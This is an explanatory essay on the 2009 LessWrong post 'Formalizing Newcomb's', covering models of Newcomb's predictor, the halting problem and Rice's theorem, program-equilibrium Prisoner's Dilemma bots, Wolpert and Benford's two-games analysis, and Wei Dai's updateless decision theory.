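# "Formalizing Newcomb's": cousin_it's 2009 post and the program models of Newcomb's problem that followed

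## Newcomb's problem and the unspecified predictor, before April 2009

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. A predictor with an excellent record sets two boxes in front of a player. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take only the opaque box ("one-box") or take both ("two-box"). The predictor put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would one-box, and otherwise left it empty. Nobody changes the contents after that.

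The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle but never published it. Gregory Benford, who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls in *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (2009) that Newcomb himself would have taken only the opaque box because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick published the problem in 1969, and philosophers have argued over the right choice ever since. In *Formalizing Newcomb's* (5 April 2009), Vladimir Slepnev, who writes as cousin_it on the discussion site LessWrong, argued that the paradox goes away once someone specifies how the predictor works.

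### Two arguments and a threshold

| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw both boxes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two boxes is a dominance argument. Taking both boxes (the lower row) pays $1,000 more in either column, and the predictor fixed the column before the player started to think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence who popularized the problem on LessWrong, states the principle in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010): if you prefer A to B when X is true, also prefer A to B when X is false, and cannot causally affect X, you should prefer A. Here X is "the opaque box is full".

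The argument for taking one box compares average payoffs. Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, calculate them for a predictor that is right 90 percent of the time. One-boxers average 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Two-boxers find the million only when the predictor is wrong, so they average 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

The predictor doesn't need to be nearly that good. Let p be the chance that it predicts correctly, the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. One-boxing has the higher average when

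1,000,000p > 1,001,000(1 − p) + 1,000p,

which comes to 2,000,000p > 1,001,000, or p > 0.5005. An accuracy of 50.05 percent is the break-even point, assuming that every dollar is worth the same to the player. Marion Ledwig's dissertation on the problem makes the point without the arithmetic, in a passage that cousin_it quotes in the LessWrong thread *Newcomb's Problem standard positions*: a friend who knows the player well would be a good enough predictor.

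(There is a catch in the word "accuracy". The calculation needs the chance of each prediction given each choice, and a good track record doesn't guarantee that. Suppose nine people in ten take both boxes, and the "predictor" writes down "both" every time. It is right 90 percent of the time, the opaque box is always empty, and one-boxing just costs $1,000. Schmidtz and Wright credit the philosopher Isaac Levi with a closely related warning.)

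Each of the two arguments rests on a general rule. Under evidential decision theory, an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome, so it one-boxes. Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects, and as people usually apply the rule, it two-boxes.

Best-news reasoning can look silly in other cases, which is a large part of why two-boxers reject it. Schmidtz and Wright retell an example of Nozick's. Joe's father is either Stu, who died of an inheritable disease, or Tom, who didn't have it. The disease is genetically linked to a taste for academic life. Joe would like to be an academic, but going into athletics would be better news about which man is his father. Nozick thought it would be wild to pick athletics for that reason, because Joe's choice of career can't change who his father is. Two-boxers see the million in the same way, since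 the player's choice can't change whether it is there.

### A being with no stated method

Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, asks only that the player have "enormous confidence" in the being's predictions, based on many correct ones in the past. He adds in parentheses that one might tell a story in which the being comes from another planet and has an advanced science, or tell a longer story. Later writers have chosen various predictors. Slate's *Thinking inside the boxes* (2002) suggests a genie, an alien intelligence, a supercomputer that scans minds, or God.

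The predictor's method doesn't affect the averages above, which depend only on the probabilities. It matters a great deal to a causal decision theorist, because the player can influence the contents of the box under some methods but not others. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* lists cases in which one-boxing is uncontroversial. In one, the predictor always puts the million in, then drops it through a hidden trapdoor if the player tries to take the second box.

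In 2001 the philosopher Nick Bostrom built a puzzle on this dependence, and Yudkowsky retells it. The player doesn't know whether the predictor has already filled the box or is waiting to see the choice first. A second, perfectly reliable predictor then announces that either the player will take both boxes and the first predictor will move afterwards, or the player will take one box and the first predictor has already moved. A causal decision theorist who leans toward taking both boxes has a reason to take only one, but once inclined to take only one, has a reason to take both. An evidential decision theorist takes one box and gets the large prize.

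Some philosophers concluded that no method could do what the story requires. J. L. Mackie wrote that the intended situation "simply cannot occur". *Against Newcomb* (Coelho 2025) uses this quotation as an epigraph.

### Aaronson's copy and Slezak's illusion

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson once held that view. In the blog post *Dude, it's like you read my mind* he takes the predictor seriously and asks what it would have to be.

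Aaronson's argument starts from the observation that a player can base the decision on anything. His example is a player who remembers summer camp, counts the letters in "Camp Kirkville, Andrew, candy bar", gets 27, and takes one box because 27 is odd. To foresee this, a predictor needs the memory, the train of thought and the counting, so predicting this one choice is as hard as predicting everything else about the person. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", after the NP-complete problems of computer science, each of which is at least as hard as every other problem in the class NP. A predictor that succeeds must therefore be running a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of the player. The player then can't tell which copy is deliberating, even by pinching themselves, because the other copy does the same.

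Given that doubt, even a causal decision theorist can one-box. Let q be the player's credence in being the simulated copy. If the player is the copy, choosing one box causes the predictor to put in $1,000,000. If the player is the real one, choosing both boxes gains $1,000. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000q > 1,000(1 − q), which is true for any q above 1/1001, and the argument requires no backward causation. The calculation holds only if the copy cares about the real player's money rather than its own, which Aaronson says in the comments he is assuming.

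He also shows that the player can't do better by tossing a coin. If the player one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor fills the box with the same probability, the expected payoff is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1.

Commenters disputed the step from prediction to copying. Wolfgang objected that the predictor only has to forecast which box the player will pick, and might need to model only a small part of the brain to do so. Aaronson answered that the player could, on a whim, bring any other part into the decision. Another commenter doubted that people, whose computing power is limited, can base a choice on just anything. The objection looks right for actual people. A crude model can easily predict someone who settled on one-boxing years ago and never thinks about summer camp. Aaronson's argument supports the narrower claim that a predictor reliable against every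 possible way of deciding would have to run a copy.

Another comment, signed Boaz, resembles the program models that came later. Boaz suggested treating free will as the choice of which circuit to run, and requiring the player to hand that circuit over to the predictor. The player would clearly want to hand over a one-boxing circuit. Aaronson liked this suggestion very much. By 2009 the simulation idea was in general circulation. When a reader of his post admired the idea, cousin_it declined the credit without mentioning Aaronson, saying that it had come up more than once on the blog Overcoming Bias and was in Wikipedia's article on the paradox.

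By contrast, the philosopher Peter Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, calls the puzzle a pseudo-problem that needs dissolving rather than solving. He argues that because the puzzle is science fiction, we needn't ask how the predictor works, and in fact mustn't. In his view, philosophers who look for a plausible causal story, such as an early brain scan, are rewriting the puzzle to make it go away.

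Slezak argues that the problem that remains is circular. David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, had already equated the puzzle with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two separated prisoners does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both inform than if neither does. Slezak adds that in Newcomb's version the other prisoner is the player, seen through the predictor. He writes the circle as two statements: the player chooses the opposite of whatever the predictor predicts, and the predictor predicts whatever the player chooses. Together, these imply that the player chooses the opposite of what the player chooses, which has the form of the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false").

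The derivation is fine, but its first premise isn't in Newcomb's story. Nothing there obliges the player to defy the prediction, and the player doesn't know what it was because the box is opaque. A player who simply takes one box contradicts nothing. Slezak's proposal for a laboratory version is also hard to reconcile with his ban on asking about methods, because it gives the predictor an ordinary causal mechanism. Electrodes on the scalp would detect the brain activity that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding, and a computer would fill the box or leave it empty accordingly.

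### Programs that predict programs

Something close to Slezak's circle also arises in computer science, where "predict" has an exact meaning. The player is a program that outputs either "one-box" or "two-box", and the predictor is another program that must output the same word in advance.

A program's source code is text, which another program can take as input. A crude predictor might read the player's source code without running it and predict "two-box" if the only line is `return "two-box"`. A predictor can also simulate the player by carrying out its instructions one by one and checking the output, the way a laptop can run a game written for an old console. If the player uses no randomness and eventually answers, a faithful simulation gives the right prediction.

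If the player starts by simulating the predictor, and the predictor starts by simulating the player, neither simulation ever finishes, because each one opens another inside itself. This is infinite recursion, and the shortest example is a function `f` whose whole definition is "return `f()`".

The halting problem is to determine in advance whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. Some cases are trivial, such as `while True: pass`, which runs forever. Others are as hard as unsolved problems in mathematics. For example, a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops when it finds one, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false.

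The standard proof is a diagonal argument: assume that the perfect predictor exists, then write a program that consults it and does the reverse.

```
def contrary():
    if predict(contrary) == "one-box":
        return "two-box"
    else:
        return "one-box"
```

Whatever `predict` outputs about `contrary` is wrong. It can avoid error only by never giving an answer.

Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute. If some programs have a behavioral property, such as outputting "one-box", and others lack it, then no program can correctly report, for every program, whether it has that property. (Questions about a program's text, such as whether it is longer than a hundred characters, are easy.) A predictor can still be right about many programs, including any player whose code is the single line `return "one-box"`.

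Unlike the player in Newcomb's problem, `contrary` has a working copy of the predictor that it can call. Whether a player could ever get one depends on what kind of thing the predictor is, which Nozick doesn't specify.

### LessWrong in the spring of 2009

LessWrong was weeks old in April 2009, and its readers knew the problem mainly through *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (Yudkowsky, 2008). In that essay, the predictor is Omega, a superintelligence from another galaxy that has been right on all 100 observed occasions. Like Nozick, Yudkowsky does not specify how the predictor works.

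Yudkowsky objected to two-boxing because two-boxers lose. They say that Omega rewards irrational people and that losing isn't their fault. He replied that Omega pays according to the predicted choice and ignores the reasoning behind it, so anyone can collect the million by one-boxing. "Rational agents should WIN", he wrote, and an agent who envies someone else's mere choice should make that choice. He also argued from his own field, self-modifying AI, that an AI that two-boxes and expects to meet Omega later will rewrite itself to one-box, since even causal decision theorists agree that committing yourself before Omega makes its prediction is worth a million dollars.

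Yudkowsky conceded that verbal arguments for one-boxing are easy to make, and that the hard part is finding a mathematical theory that recommends one-boxing here without giving absurd advice elsewhere. He said that he had worked one out but had shelved the write-up when it started turning into a small book, and that he might finish it if a university would take it as a PhD thesis. This was timeless decision theory, in which an agent treats its decision as the output of an abstract computation that may also be running elsewhere, for instance in the predictor's model of the agent. He published an outline, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, in August 2009 and the long version in 2010, so in April 2009 readers had only his claim that a solution existed, without the mathematics.

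At least six posts from March and the first days of April 2009 linked to the 2008 essay. One was Yudkowsky's *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, of 3 April, in which he restated Newcomb's problem with an Omega that is right 99 times out of 100 and worried that people were misreading his slogan.

Two days later cousin_it posted. He said he was prompted by another member, taw, who had been urging the site to put Newcomb's problem into mathematics, and by Yudkowsky, who had told him to post things he liked instead of complaining. In the comments he explained that he was sick of seeing people cite the problem as an important example, and that the easiest way to get rid of it was to "solve" it.

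## The April 2009 post: four kinds of predictor, and the replies

cousin_it's post takes about a minute to read and contains no code. In it he lists four ways that Omega might work, gives a verdict on each, and declares the matter settled. When the comments turned to what the problem has to do with real life, he said that the point of the post had been to demonstrate its "craziness and irrelevance".

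In the comments, Paul Crowley proposed a fifth predictor, which cheats, and cousin_it replied by naming all five cases.

| Name | How Omega gets it right | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temporal Omega | Reads the choice from the future through a time loop | One-box |
| Simulator Omega | Runs the player's decision procedure | One-box |
| Terminating Omega | Scans the player's brain and calculates the choice without simulating it | The player can build the same scanner and defy it |
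| Singleton Omega | Does the same, in a universe with room for only one such scanner | Nobody can ever model it mathematically |
| Cheating Omega (Crowley's) | Puts the million in after the choice, by conjuring or unknown powers | One-box |

### The time loop and the simulation

With a temporal Omega, the player's act causes the contents of the box, so causal decision theory recommends taking one box and the disagreement disappears. The usual story also says that the money is already there or it isn't, but in a time loop that is no longer a reason to take both boxes. cousin_it openly accepted this departure from the usual story, telling another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, that the problem statement contradicts itself, so any workable model has to make some part of it false.

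With a simulator Omega, the player's decision procedure runs twice, and the player can't tell which run they are in. cousin_it calls this indexical uncertainty and concludes that the player should one-box, so that Omega gives the "real you" the million. Aaronson had already given this answer, and the calculation is the same as for his player. A causal reasoner who cares only about the real payout should one-box if p, the probability of being the simulation, is above 1/1001. At p = 1/2, the expected payout from one-boxing is $499,500 higher than from two-boxing.

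The threshold is this low only because the two prizes are so unequal. Constructor Theory's *Newcomb's Paradox*, a page from a research programme in physics, has a version with puppies. An automaton may open box A alone or boxes A and B. Box B always holds one puppy. Box A holds three if the predictor's simulation opened only A, and one otherwise. In the simulation, opening only A adds two puppies to the real total, and in reality it gives up one, so the causal argument needs 2p > 1 − p, or p above 1/3. (The page itself doesn't use probabilities. It argues that a perfect simulation and the automaton must reason identically from identical inputs, so both open one box.)

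The LessWrong post *Omega lies* points out that Omega falsely tells the simulated player that it has already made its decision. cousin_it had already made the same point to Nesov. Omega could easily avoid the lie by saying, "Either I am simulating you now, or this is real and I have already predicted you", and a player who cares only about the real money would reason exactly as before.

JGWeissman, another commenter, asked what happens if the two runs can differ. His Omega flips a coin, shows the real player the true result, and shows the simulated player the opposite one. Suppose the player one-boxes on heads and two-boxes on tails. If the coin lands heads, the simulated player saw tails and took both boxes, so the real player opens an empty box and gets $0. If it lands tails, the simulated player saw heads and took one box, so the real player takes both and gets $1,001,000. With a fair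 coin, the player averages $500,500, while one-boxing either way guarantees $1,000,000. With a biased coin, this strategy beats always one-boxing only if the chance of heads is below 1/1001.

cousin_it was happy with this example. Some implementations of a simulator let the player cheat and some don't, he replied, and either way ordinary analysis gives the answer without any paradox.

### The scanner and the contrarian

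The terminating Omega might read the player's choice from a Fourier transform of their brainwaves, which splits the signal into frequencies. cousin_it objects that the player could then build an identical scanner, find out what Omega predicted, and do as they please. "Hilarity ensues", he writes, and he explains in the comments that a player could learn that Omega expects two-boxing, then one-box and get nothing.

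His argument needs a scanner that always finishes. A simulator would fall into infinite recursion and never produce a prediction to defy.

Two short programs make the argument easier to check. They are a reconstruction and don't come from the post. In both, `scan` is the player's copy of Omega's scanner, which takes a program and outputs the predicted act. The first, `contrarian`, is the `contrary` program of the diagonal argument with `scan` in place of `predict`. The second, `greedy`, ignores the prediction:

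```
# Reconstruction
def greedy():
    prediction = scan(greedy)
    return "two-box"        # whatever the prediction was
```

| Program | Output of `scan` | Act | Prediction | Payout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `contrarian` | one-box | two-box | wrong | $1,001,000 |
| `contrarian` | two-box | one-box | wrong | $0 |
| `greedy` | one-box | two-box | wrong | $1,001,000 |
| `greedy` | two-box | two-box | right | $1,000 |

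No output of `scan` is right about `contrarian`. So cousin_it has a valid proof that no predictor that always answers can be right about every player that can run it.

But `greedy` has the same scanner and causes no trouble. An accurate scanner outputs "two-box", Omega leaves the opaque box empty, and the program collects $1,000. Knowing the prediction isn't enough to produce a contradiction, because the player also has to go against it, and that can be expensive. When the scanner's output is "two-box", `contrarian` walks away from the only $1,000 on offer. Someone who just wants money and has seen the output will take both boxes whatever it was, by the dominance argument, and Omega can predict that perfectly well. (A player who one-boxes regardless gets the million, and has no use for a scanner.)

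Yudkowsky made nearly this point in his first comment on the post. He had been assuming the terminating Omega all along. He wrote that Rice's theorem stops Omega from predicting every possible computation, but not from predicting people, who seem strongly attached to their opinions about Newcomb's problem. He added that anyone who wants to work out Omega's move first, as `greedy` does, wants to do so in order to take both boxes, and that Omega knows this too.

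Elsewhere in the thread, Yudkowsky offered AIs that know each other's source code as a real application of the problem, and cousin_it replied only "Rice's theorem". When Yudkowsky objected, cousin_it said the theorem is evidence that Omega is a time loop or a simulator rather than a scanner. This overreaches, because the theorem doesn't establish how often programs that defeat a scanner turn up, and an Omega that plays only with people may never meet one.

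The commenter brianm wanted a case in which Omega uses a scanner and the player doesn't know how it works. cousin_it replied that the player's ignorance makes no difference, because if anyone could in principle copy the scanner, reality would contain a contradiction, so such a scanner is impossible. brianm answered, "No - it just means it can't be perfect", and argued that a scanner that is right 99.9999999 percent of the time is as good as a perfect one for the problem's purposes. According to brianm, so is a scanner that fails only on players who have a copy of it, if nobody can build a copy.

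cousin_it left that reply unanswered, and it looks decisive. The case for one-boxing on average payoffs needs only 50.05 percent accuracy. If one player in a thousand is a contrarian with a scanner and Omega reads everyone else correctly, its record is still 99.9 percent.

### An Omega that declines to play

Another commenter, orthonormal, tried to close the loophole by changing the rules. His Omega terminates, and it doesn't offer the game to players whose behavior would produce a contradiction. It plays probabilistically against anyone who decides probabilistically, and the player can't get an accurate Omega for private use.

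cousin_it thought that this wrecked the problem. Omega is supposed to care only about which boxes the player takes, and here it was forbidding certain thoughts. An Omega that punishes people for how they reason might as well reward only irrational people. He had put the same complaint in the post: if Omega bans mechanical aids to self-inspection, it limits how rational the player may be, and "this wasn't the deal".

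JGWeissman replied that Omega doesn't handicap the player's thinking by refusing a paradoxical game. A line of thought that ends in a paradox wins nothing, so the player loses nothing when Omega rules it out. That seems right for a player who wants money, since `greedy` and the steady one-boxer can both still play.

cousin_it then tried randomizing. The player uses the scanner to find the probability p that Omega assigns to one-boxing, and then one-boxes with probability 1 − p. JGWeissman noticed that this has a stable answer: at p = 1/2 the prediction and the behavior agree. It isn't a good answer for the player, though. If Omega fills the box with probability 1/2 and the player independently one-boxes with probability 1/2, the expected payoff is $500,500, about half of what a steady one-boxer gets.

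In his last argument against orthonormal, he claimed that a player doesn't need an exact replica of Omega, because any weak attempt at introspection gives a little information about what Omega saw, and so every living person would fail the test. But he conflated having this information with acting against it. Someone who looks inward, finds that they are going to one-box, and then does so poses no problem for Omega's prediction.

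### What counts as a simulation

The post depends on a sharp distinction between simulating a player and predicting the player in some other way. The commenter smoofra doubted that distinction, since any scan detailed enough to predict a choice seems to amount to simulating the person. SoullessAutomaton replied by safely predicting something smoofra would not do in the next 24 hours, and asked whether making that prediction had required a simulation. cousin_it agreed with smoofra. He thought even the singleton Omega was more likely than the scanner, and had included the scanner because omitting it would have been dishonest.

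JGWeissman asked cousin_it to say what he was forbidding the terminating Omega to do, without using the word "simulation". cousin_it answered that Omega must not create indexical uncertainty, meaning that the player must be able to assume they are in the real world. JGWeissman pointed out that this condition is about the player's state of mind and doesn't specify which calculations Omega may carry out. Even a guess could count as a very crude, inaccurate simulation.

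cousin_it then conceded that he had no proof that his list was complete, and he doubted that a proof was possible. He said the third type was better described as a device that outputs one bit in bounded time for any input. This description gives the name "terminating Omega" its exact meaning.

Even that definition doesn't separate the two types, as a further suggestion of JGWeissman's makes clear. Give the player an hour to choose, and treat running out of time as two-boxing. Omega can now simulate the player for up to an hour of simulated time and stop. This Omega is a simulator and also always terminates. A contrarian who wants to copy it has to fit a simulation of Omega, which includes up to an hour of the contrarian's own thinking, into that same hour. A player with much less computing power than Omega can't do it, and just times out. What protects the prediction is Omega's larger budget.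 (What happens when the player has the larger budget became a problem of its own, under the name "Agent simulates predictor".)

cousin_it objected to the singleton Omega for a similar reason. He said that if only one scanner can exist, God's for example, nobody can ever model it mathematically. A commenter called Emile asked why not. Omega might be running the universe on a computer, and could pause it whenever it needed to calculate something. The player inside can't do that, but the setup can still be described. cousin_it replied that the scenario doesn't even require a God, only an intelligence more powerful than the player. In that case, he said, the player can't be perfectly rational and has to approximate. His own approximation was to believe a powerful agent that has always told the truth, which means taking one box.

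The verdict on singleton Omega doesn't follow from its premise. In program terms, a predictor that the player can't copy is a function that the player's code can't call, and such functions are common.

### Whether the method matters

Nesov thought the whole exercise missed the point. He saw Newcomb's problem as a way to test decision theories: if a theory outputs a choice you think is wrong, you fix the theory. In his view, how Omega makes its prediction "doesn't affect you, shouldn't concern you", as long as Omega is usually right.

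cousin_it turned this around. A theory that works in real life and fails on a strange test is a reason to fix the test. Nesov's answer was that such a failure should make you doubt both. A third commenter, byrnema, said that the method concerned her a great deal, because it determines how many boxes she ought to take. The exchange ended when cousin_it said goodbye and refused to spend any more time on it.

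Nesov and cousin_it disagreed less than the tone suggests, since both would one-box. When brianm asked what he would do without knowing Omega's method, cousin_it said that he would one-box, giving most weight to the time loop and the simulator because he found it hard to imagine the others working. But his argument relies on the choice causally affecting the money in each workable case. If Omega is just a very good judge of character, with no loop and no copy, the choice has no such effect, and standard causal decision theory still recommends taking both boxes. Nesov wanted a theory that gets this case right too, which the post doesn't supply.

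The replies also included a criterion for when a case is really like Newcomb's problem. cousin_it had posted, as an example of idiocy, a philosopher's "medical Newcomb problem" about migraine sufferers whose attacks tend to follow eating chocolate. An oncoming migraine causes the craving for chocolate, so avoiding chocolate is a sign that no migraine is coming but doesn't prevent one. MBlume objected that this isn't Newcomb's problem, because in Newcomb's problem the correlation runs through the player's own decision procedure, and a decision about chocolate has no such link to a migraine. Yudkowsky noted that some authors call any case "Newcomblike" if evidential and causal decision theory disagree about it, as they do here.

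The philosopher Toby Ord raised the most serious difficulty when he took up the challenge to name a mechanism. Suppose that the player is deterministic and Omega calculates the choice in advance, as people might with an insect or a computer program. Ord interpreted the claim that the player "could" take the other box in the usual way for a deterministic world: the player would have taken it if they had wanted to. But there are two ways to imagine the player wanting something else. If a small miracle changes the player's desires just before the choice, Omega has already done its calculation and the player should two-box. If the player's desires were already different before Omega looked, Omega would have calculated a different answer and the player should one-box. Ord considered both readings equally valid.

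Programs make the ambiguity easy to see. Suppose a player's entire code is `return "one-box"`, and Omega reads the code and fills the box. To ask what this player would have earned by two-boxing, someone has to edit the line. The player gets $1,001,000 if the edit happens after Omega reads the code, and $1,000 if it happens before.

cousin_it never replied to this, although he later held up Ord's list of mechanisms as an example of what he wanted from Nesov. It counts directly against his claim, made during the argument with Nesov, that the paradox "utterly disappears" given any concrete implementation of Omega. Ord's Omega is concrete, and the disagreement is still there.

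### Fearful and Realist

In the same month as the post, the physicists David Wolpert and Gregory Benford reached a related conclusion in a different way. In *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* they argue that the story conflates two games, one played by Fearful, who takes one box, and the other by Realist, who takes both.

Write y for the player's choice and g for the prediction. Fearful breaks up their joint probability as

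P(y, g) = P(g | y) P(y).

The predictor fixes P(g | y), which is its accuracy, and the player sets P(y). If the accuracy is high enough, the best setting is to take one box for certain. Realist, who thinks of the choice as free of the prediction, writes instead

P(y, g) = P(y) P(g).

Here the predictor fixes P(g), the player again sets P(y), and the best setting is to take both boxes, whatever P(g) is.

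Nobody can play both games at once. Suppose the predictor is right 90 percent of the time whichever choice the player makes, and the player takes both boxes with probability 3/4. The predictor foresees both boxes with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, and in those cases the player takes both 0.675/0.7, or 96 percent, of the time. When it foresees one box, the player takes both only 0.075/0.3, or 25 percent, of the time. Realist requires the choice to be independent of the prediction, and here it isn't. The same thing happens at any accuracy above one half, unless the player always makes the same choice. Wolpert and Benford conclude that Newcomb's question is "not properly posed", and that it has a unique answer once someone specifies the game.

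They agree with cousin_it that the puzzle is underspecified, but he wants a mechanism, while they want to know who controls which probability. They argue that the conflict between the games doesn't depend on the predictor's exact accuracy, the payoffs or even the order of events. The predictor could make its "prediction" by looking at the choice after it was made. Fearful would then worry about being seen, and Realist would believe that the choice can stay hidden. Crowley's Omega, which cheats, is clearly playing Fearful's game.

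Their framework also covers the contrarian, a player who sets P(y | g) so that the choice is always the opposite of the prediction. The scanner sets P(g | y) so that the two always match, and no joint distribution satisfies both conditions. The paper's term for a game with such an impossible combination of strategies is "over-played".

The exception for players who always make the same choice probably covers most people with an opinion about the problem, so it deserves more attention than it gets. For these players, a prediction can be perfectly accurate and still be independent of the choice. Wolpert and Benford concede in a footnote that a player who can only always take one box or always take both does better with one box against such a predictor. The February 2010 version of *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* has another footnote about a player who may first pick which game to play.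 That player should pick Realist's game only if the chance that the box is already full is above 0.999.

The journal *Synthese* published the paper in 2013. A later article builds on it and, according to the announcement *New publication in Synthese*, makes "a crucial correction to their formal proof" but keeps the diagnosis that Newcomb's original formulation lacks causal information.

That diagnosis leaves out the most ordinary way of filling in the story, in which the prediction and the choice both depend on a third variable, the player's brain state or source code at the moment when Omega looks. With only two variables, the choice and the prediction, either one depends on the other or they are independent. With the third, they match without either causing the other, and a two-boxer can accept every probability in Fearful's calculation and still say that taking the second box adds $1,000.

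## From a list of predictors to a program that contains its agent, 2009 to 2010

About three weeks after citing Rice's theorem to dismiss Yudkowsky's source-reading AIs, cousin_it posted a model of that situation, "Re-formalizing PD" (PD is the Prisoner's Dilemma). In the post he remarked that the theorem causes no problems. The index *Less Wrong/2009 Articles/Summaries* places it between two posts of 28 April 2009.

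### Players that read or run each other

The players are programs in a tournament, and each pair meets once. Suppose two cooperators get $2 each, two defectors get $1 each, and when a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets $3 and the cooperator gets nothing.

In the first scenario each program receives the other's source code as input. cousin_it's entry works like this:

```
# Reconstruction
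def main(other):
    if other.startswith(PREFIX):
        return "cooperate"
    return anything_else(other)
# end of PREFIX

def anything_else(other):
    return "defect"
```

`PREFIX` stands for the program's own text down to the marked line. A program can contain its own text by the same method that quines use to print themselves. Two programs that begin with the prefix cooperate with each other, and they defect against any program that doesn't. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this check, because the theorem is about what programs compute and the check only compares text. Neither program runs the other, so there is no recursion.

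The idea of players that read each other's source code was older than LessWrong. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to work by Howard and McAfee in the 1980s.

cousin_it at first thought that everyone would end up cooperating. Other authors would paste the prefix in front of their own programs, which he believed would cost them nothing, and a chain reaction would follow. A commenter called Warrigal found the cost: a program with the prefix can never defect against another program with the prefix. Suppose an opponent has the prefix followed by code that cooperates with everybody. A program with the prefix earns $2 against it, and a plain defector earns $3. cousin_it agreed and corrected the post.

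A comment in the thread then proposed a weaker claim, that the original program is evolutionarily stable, so a rare newcomer can't invade a population of its copies. This is false in the strict sense of the term. Newcomers without the prefix earn at most $1 a game, while the original earns $2. But the gullible variant, which has the prefix and then cooperates unconditionally, also earns $2. It can therefore spread by chance, and after that plain defectors can invade.

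The prefix test is also brittle, since one extra comment inside the prefix makes a program fail it. Someone also has to guarantee that the code each program reads is the code that runs. When a critic said this makes it a different game from the Prisoner's Dilemma, cousin_it agreed but said the new game was interesting anyway.

In the second scenario the programs can't read each other and can only run each other in a perfect simulator. If both start by simulating, they recurse forever, as a player and a simulator Omega can. cousin_it proposed using a random number generator to avoid this. He sketched a "centipede", a program whose list of N probabilities governs when it answers and when it simulates the opponent, and left it as an exercise to find which values let it cooperate with itself.

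The simplest program of this kind, which LessWrong members discussed elsewhere as MimicBot, cooperates immediately with probability ε, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies the result. Against itself, it simulates to an average depth of 1/ε and stops with probability one. The innermost copy cooperates, so all the others do too. Defecting against MimicBot pays $3 with probability ε and $1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2ε dollars, while cooperating always pays $2, so cooperation is the best reply whenever ε is below 1/2.

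Simulating the opponent more than once is riskier. cousin_it warned that a program that always begins with two simulations of its opponent will, against itself, start an endless binary tree of simulations. Suppose each run instead exits at random with probability ε and otherwise starts two more. It then starts 2(1 − ε) runs on average, and the tree is certain to end only if that number is at most 1, which requires ε to be at least 1/2. The threat against defectors stops working once ε reaches that same value.

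cousin_it guessed that if two programs each terminate against themselves, they also terminate against each other. A commenter produced a counterexample. Program A always defects. Program B cooperates at once with probability 1/2, and otherwise keeps simulating its opponent until it sees cooperation. B against B finishes, but B against A runs forever half the time. Researchers still work on this kind of game. In AXRP's *49* (2026), an episode of a podcast, Caspar Oesterheld discusses equilibria between programs that simulate each other, and how robust they are.

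### Wei Dai's updateless agent

"Re-formalizing PD" made the players into programs, but the game was still a table of payoffs outside them. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (August 2009), Wei Dai, a programmer and regular LessWrong contributor, put the rest of the world into code as well. He wrote the post because he had little hope that Yudkowsky would publish timeless decision theory soon, and he described it as a synthesis of ideas from the forum with a few of his own. The proposal later became known as updateless decision theory, or UDT.

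Wei Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code, receives an input X containing all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. Wei Dai then asks what the consequences are of S returning Y on input X instead of some other output Z.

The most immediate consequence of choosing output Y for input X is that every program that calls S with input X receives Y. Wei Dai calls this a computational consequence. The choice also has logical consequences. If a program never calls S but calls S′, which has different code and always gives the same output as S, then the choice of Y also settles what that program does. A predictor that works out the player's choice by its own method falls into this second category.

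The physical universe, on this view, is a program that contains S. Since S may be unsure which program that is, its designer gives it a list P₁, P₂, … of world programs that it cares about, and a utility function U over their execution histories E = (E₁, E₂, …). For each possible output Y, the algorithm forms a probability distribution P_Y over the histories, and it returns the Y with the highest value of

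Σ P_Y(E) U(E), summed over all E.

S never uses X to rule out world programs and rescale the probabilities of the others, which is why the theory is called "updateless". S can ignore any program that never calls S with input X and doesn't otherwise depend on the answer, because that program makes no difference to the comparison.

Wei Dai's first example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle of Nesov's. Omega tosses a coin. On heads it asks the player for $100. On tails it pays $10,000, but only if it predicts that the player would have handed over the $100 on heads. Lightly rewritten, the world program is:

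```
def P(coin):
    balance = 100
    if coin == "heads" and S("heads") == "give $100":
        balance = balance - 100
    if coin == "tails" and Omega_Predict(S, "heads") == "give $100":
        balance = balance + 10000
    return balance
```

An agent that updates on seeing heads gives the tails run probability zero and keeps its $100. S still weighs both runs equally. With a perfect predictor, paying leaves an average balance of (0 + 10,100)/2 = $5,050, and refusing leaves $100. If the predictor is right with probability p, paying is better when p exceeds 0.505.

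Wei Dai doesn't show the body of `Omega_Predict`. S has to examine the function and estimate how its output depends on S's own. In April, Nesov had held that the player needn't care about Omega's method, while cousin_it had held that everything depended on it. For S, the method matters only insofar as it affects that dependence, and simulation and clever analysis can work equally well.

Wei Dai leaves the hard part of the estimate to a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which he assumes but doesn't specify. His open problems include how to design it and how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs.

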